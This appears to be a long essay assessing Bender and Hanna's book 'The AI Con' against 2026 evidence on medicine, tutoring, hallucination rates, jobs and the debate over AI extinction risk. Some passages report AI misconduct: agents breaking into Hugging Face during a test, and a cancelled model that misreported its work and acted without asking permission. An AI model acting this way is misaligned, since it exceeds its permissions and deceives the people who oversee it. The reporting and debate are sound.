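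Bender writes that an LLM models which words tend to follow which, and that the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. That is plausible for a conversation, where a generous reader fills the gaps. But the Unique Games proof has a version in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so its validity doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. One can still deny that the model "reasoned", but that implies that theorems experts had failed to prove for decades can be proved without reasoning.

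The result applies only partly to other work. In mathematics a computer can check an answer easily, which helps in training a model and discarding its wrong answers. No such checker exists for a legal brief or a social worker's report. Bender and Hanna have continued to focus on such uses. In the summer and autumn their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, covered chatbots practising medicine and a Medicare programme whose patients blamed AI for leaving them in pain, and its newsletter discussed how to evaluate a detector of machine-written text.

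### Medicine and teaching

Bender and Hanna warn about chatbots in medicine in their chapter on public services. Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO against generalist physicians in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Each case began with limited information, and the doctor or the system had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that the system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

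The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary care than the very hard set, because a generalist would normally refer the patients in that set to a specialist. The gap in the emergency cases is still 33 percentage points. But the patients were simulated, so they didn't mumble, forget their medicines or need a physical examination, and Microsoft was testing its own product.

The system does well on the questions that Bender wants buyers to ask. A case history and test results contain much of the information needed for a diagnosis, and the system's accuracy has been measured, though not yet in a clinic. The result has little bearing on the Medicare complaint, since a program that diagnoses well may still be unfair in deciding who gets treatment. But it weakens the book's assumption that a patient sent to a chatbot necessarily gets a worse diagnosis.

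Bender titled a November 2025 essay *Chatbots Are Antithetical to Learning*. Three randomised trials from 2026 did not consistently find that chatbots harm learning.

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). That would move a middling pupil to about the 60th percentile. The stronger students gained most.
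- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor, much like the gains without one. The pupils seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student down to about the 36th percentile.

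The university result weakens the case for selling tutors to students, and the effect is larger than the gain in Sierra Leone. One possible explanation is that teachers in Sierra Leone decided how the class used the software, while students working alone may let a chatbot do the exercise. But the trials also differ in country, age and product, so they can't establish this. Google, like Microsoft, was testing its own software. A school could reasonably try a tutor in teacher-run lessons and measure the results before buying it for everyone.

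### Errors and guesses

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, developed by starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with those than with text.

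Scores like these are far better than a Magic 8 ball would get, but even a low error rate adds up over a long job. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 3 percent chance of error, and nobody checks the work, it comes out entirely right only 54 percent of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). People also expect someone who can handle hard questions to handle easy ones, but a model can prove theorems and still misread a simple picture, so users have no obvious way to tell which tasks are safe to give it.

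The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a separate problem, how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

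Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent means it gives about 12 wrong answers to the other 20 and declines 8, while a rate of 4 percent means it gives about one wrong answer and declines 19. A model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate, so the rate is useful only alongside the number of correct answers.

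Bender and Hanna treat confident falsehood as a consequence of generating text from word patterns. All four models generate text this way, yet one bluffs about fifteen times as often as another, so much of the bluffing must come from choices that companies make in training. Customers and regulators can press companies to change those choices. Criticizing the companies for them is a stronger complaint than claiming that their products can't do any better.

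### Jobs

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the book contradicts itself on work: "If AI produces useless slop, then how is it replacing writers?" The Philosophical Salon had made a similar objection. The reply to both is that an employer can gain from worse work. A website might pay a writer $400 for an article that brings in $600, for a profit of $200. If a chatbot draft with a quick edit costs $50 and brings in only $300, because some readers give up on it, the profit rises to $250. The owner gains $50, the writer loses the job and the readers get a worse article.

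So "useless" has to mean "worse than what it replaced", not "worth nothing". AI can also lead to job losses without doing any work. Bender told *El Mundo* in December 2025 that companies can use AI as an excuse to harm workers. A manager who already wants to cut staff can cite a chatbot even if nobody uses it.

It is less clear whether any of this has happened on a large scale. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI,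 which points to another cause, such as a weak economy.

The Canadian finding is a good reason not to blame AI for every young person who can't find work. It doesn't explain the American gap, because a general slump should hurt exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Some other cause that hurts exposed jobs more could still explain it. The most likely reading is that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations and that there has been no general loss of jobs, as the title of the American study says.

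Evidence on productivity is thin as well. Storm cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80 percent reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. The finding on productivity helps Bender and Hanna's case against the companies, but the one on employment counts equally against their warnings about jobs. In *The AI productivity paradox*, Platformer reports that managers say AI makes them more productive but workers do not. Managers' opinions are therefore a poor substitute for measuring output, especially when the managers also decide whom to hire.

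The book's concern for workers would still apply, and might be more pressing, if the software were good. A studio that can get a decent script from a chatbot has more reason to cut writers' fees than one that can't. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, make a roughly similar argument. They criticise people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss LLMs, and those who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. The issue, they write, is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They ask what people lose when pattern-matching replaces slowly thinking something through, and who loses work, pointing especially to jobs that women have traditionally done.

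This position is consistent with the Unique Games proof, unlike the Magic 8 ball comparison. It also fits the university trial, where students with a capable tutor got lower grades. Bender has not softened her view. In August 2026 she promoted a newsletter issue on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. But asking whom a working system harms requires counting its benefits too, such as a correct diagnosis for a patient. It also changes the accusation, because a product that does what its seller promised isn't a con, even if it is bad for the people who lose work to it.

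## Are warnings of extinction part of the sales pitch?

Bender and Hanna also accuse the industry of selling AI through fear. Their main example, which opens the book, is a meeting in Washington in late 2023, the eighth of nine forums on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom) and p(hope). A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, along with civil rights groups and venture capitalists. Their p(doom) estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

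Bender and Hanna think this was the wrong question. They write that while officials discussed imaginary catastrophes, software was already contributing to real ones, such as wrongful arrests in Detroit and the war in Gaza, where the Israeli army used a system called The Gospel to choose targets faster.

### Two sides of the same coin

The book's sixth chapter turns this complaint into an argument:

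1. Boosters, who promise great benefits from AI, and doomers, who fear it will kill us, both treat AI as a single powerful force that is certain to arrive.
2. That picture flatters the product, because a company whose software might end the world must have built something extraordinary.
3. The frightening version rests on fantasy. Writing "p(doom)" makes a guess look like a statistic.
4. Talk of doom draws lawmakers away from the harms AI does now.
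5. People should therefore drop the whole framing, not look for a middle position between hope and doom.

Bender told KQED that boosters and doomers hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". According to reading notes in *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (Wink, 2026), Bender and Hanna compare AI tools to the panopticon rather than nuclear weapons. The panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

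Bender and Hanna also refuse to ally with safety researchers. When Vice President Kamala Harris linked the two groups' concerns around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, they objected that their own work starts from civil rights and economic fairness, while safety research starts from "fake scenarios". *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears* (Hughey, 2025) compares the call for unity to colour-blind racism, in which powerful people protect unfair institutions by declining to talk about race. Safety researchers, whom the book describes as mostly white men in rich countries, claim to protect "everyone" and so rank their own worries first. Bender and Hanna expect that anyone who allied with them would waste time proving that racial and economic inequality matter at all.

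### Danger without sentience

The most direct reply to the chapter comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who is not a safety researcher. He objects that the book describes doomers as afraid of machines that become "sentient" enough to have their own interests. A system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. Companies are training AI to carry out long plans, and a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

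Bender came close to making the same point herself. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) watched recordings of a panel on AI's "existential threat" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that zoos show what happens to the less intelligent species. Bender answered that plenty of viruses and bacteria can kill people. This is a good objection to Tegmark, but it also means something can be deadly without having a mind.

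Another panellist, the computer scientist David Krueger, said he was worried about agents acting without supervision, not about chatbots. Hanna asked why he focused on the software's autonomy rather than on the people who connect it to critical systems. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a present harm of a kind that safety researchers warn about. Hanna's question is still a good one, because people decide what an agent can access, but to decide sensibly they must take seriously what it might do with that access.

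The book rejects alignment, the work of making AI pursue what its makers or users intend, partly because alignment supposedly assumes "that AI development is inevitable". Bentham's Bulldog replies that a government can plan for bioweapons without thinking their development is inevitable. Some doomers agree with Bender and Hanna that society can stop AI development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is not a reply to Bender and Hanna, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a halt.

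### Probabilities without data

Bender and Hanna say that doomers make an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on the other side. A year before the book came out, Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

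Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

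He admits that nobody can calculate such a risk for AI from past cases. But risk managers often have to rely on rough, disputed estimates from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Bender and Hanna are right that answers ranging from 0 to 90 percent aren't a measurement. But anyone who tells lawmakers to ignore the danger is assuming the probability is close to zero, and has no better data for that estimate.

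Price's rule could prohibit almost anything if imagining a big enough disaster were enough to apply it. He replies that leading scientists are giving these warnings and that their estimates are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on trusting experts, and he concedes that major figures disagree. The dispute is then about whether experts' guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet are informative. They are probably good enough to justify research and precautions, but not to choose between estimates of 5 percent and 50 percent.

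### Longtermism and eugenics

Bender and Hanna see longtermism behind the fear of extinction. Longtermism is the view that the far future matters greatly because so many people may live in it. *Beyond the Hype* calls longtermism and related ideologies "eugenicist in their origins and implications". *The AI Con* makes the connection through transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human limits. Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist.

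The later history is better evidence of a link between transhumanism and talk of existential risk. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces this link through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he coined the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman. The next year he argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing risks to it should be our top moral priority.

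Bentham's Bulldog answers that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. He notes that a eugenicist founded Planned Parenthood, but that this tells us little about whether it is a good institution. He also objects to the claim that longtermists ignore people in poor countries. He says effective altruists, whose movement overlaps with longtermism, fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries.

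The remaining charge, about implications, is more serious because it concerns what people want now. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. The article calls the difference crucial for understanding Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who feared only final extinction might accept a future in which posthumans replaced us, and people asked to help save humanity would want to know that. But the fear of AI doesn't depend on longtermism, since a parent who has never heard of Bostrom can object to software that might kill her children.

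### Do the warnings distract the public?

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. One reason to doubt this is that people who learn of a new danger from a technology don't usually become less worried about the ones they already knew about.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

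Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. The researchers realised that "capability" might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

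The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with people who read none. The adjusted P value corrects for testing 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
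| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
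| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm rose, only one of them significantly. The seventh, in Study 2, fell by 0.42, which the distraction hypothesis predicts but which just missed significance. The drop didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants and had each one rate every statement instead of one per category. It was probably chance, but a single failed replication can't rule out a small effect.

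Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, so the experiments are better evidence of the effects of brief reading than of a long campaign.

### Lawmakers' time and research money

Bender and Hanna's argument depends more on how senators spend their time and where foundations send their money, which a survey of the public can't show. Events in 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent in politics, give some evidence.

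Sanders told his panel that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat. Bender replied on the podcast that one of Schumer's nine forums was entirely about it, which would leave eight with other main subjects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. Britain's summit the next month fits the accusation better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

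Foundations kept funding work on present harms. The Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants that year to groups including the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, Hanna's own institute. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. These figures make severe distraction unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder effect, because foundations take months to decide on grants and these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

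Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the evidence contradicted the argument, both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. He wrote that since the executive order, people working on AI ethics and on AI safety had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

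Some organisations now address both present harms and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, writes in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, published the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers flagged military use as an emerging present harm, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from earlier bans on it. This concern is close to Bender and Hanna's complaint about The Gospel.

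Sanders is a harder case. A few weeks before his panel, he held a press conference on AI with unions of nurses, teachers and car workers, which Nathalie Maréchal, the podcast's guest, attended and admired. Hanna complained that he mentioned labour and data centres only in passing at the panel. Discussing extinction left less time for wages, but Sanders hadn't given up on labour or data centres.

### Who gains from the warnings?

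The accusation of marketing covers people with very different interests, and is most plausible for executives who warn about AI while building it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning of extreme risks from "powerful AI". He likens this AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", so his warning also describes the product his company is building. Amodei and three of his colleagues, including Kaplan, also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

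Gebru restated the charge in November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that the coded message is utopia if "the good guys" control AI and apocalypse if they don't. She thinks the companies were amplifying this message to sell shares and win defence contracts. Her version explains why a company would advertise its product by saying it could kill people. If somebody is going to build it anyway, investors and governments have a reason to pay the builder they trust most.

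Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying that people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This is nearly Gebru's coded message, except that Coxon presents it as a sincere belief, which can also help a company raise money.

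Gebru's account has two weaknesses. She recalls that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every single human. ChatGPT came out seven years later, so the fear can't have begun as an advertisement for it. She also says that companies now use the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. If the same motive explains both selling and not selling, neither decision is evidence of that motive.

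A better test is whether companies give up money because of the risks they describe. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was more capable than earlier models but, compared with its predecessor, less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Dropping a nearly finished product is expensive, which counts against the idea that safety talk is only for show. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop it, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. Zeff calls the decision rare.

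Amodei has also called for mandatory government vetting of advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such a rule could cost Anthropic money, though a large company can afford the checks more easily than a small rival.

The charge fits independent researchers less well. Bengio and Russell were prominent academics long before the chatbot boom. On the podcast Hanna said that scientists like Bengio had got "lost in the sauce", which accuses them of being wrong, not of selling anything. She told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which everyone dies, worked at OpenAI. He had left before the scenario came out. Money can still influence this group. Maréchal says that effective altruists are paying for fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns. This is a reason to check researchers' arguments carefully, but it doesn't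 make them salespeople for companies that many of them want to restrain.

The accusation fails against campaigners who want a halt. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". Soares and the leaders of PauseAI signed it. The Center was also behind the 2023 extinction statement, which Anthropic's leaders had signed. It was now making much the same accusation against the company as Gebru.

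The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether the warnings put buyers off or persuaded them that Anthropic had something powerful. Bender and Hanna could still be right about the effect on investors, since a warning can help a company even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. But they would need evidence about why people bought the shares.

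The statement also bears on Bender and Hanna's refusal to join forces. Its signers include Price, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the philosopher Émile Torres, who campaigns against longtermism and related ideologies. Torres could sign alongside Soares without accepting his view of the future. But the statement is about concentrated power, loss of control and broken safety promises. It doesn't mention wrongful arrests, badly paid data workers or carbon emissions, the kind of issues that Bender and Hanna had predicted would struggle for a place in such an alliance.
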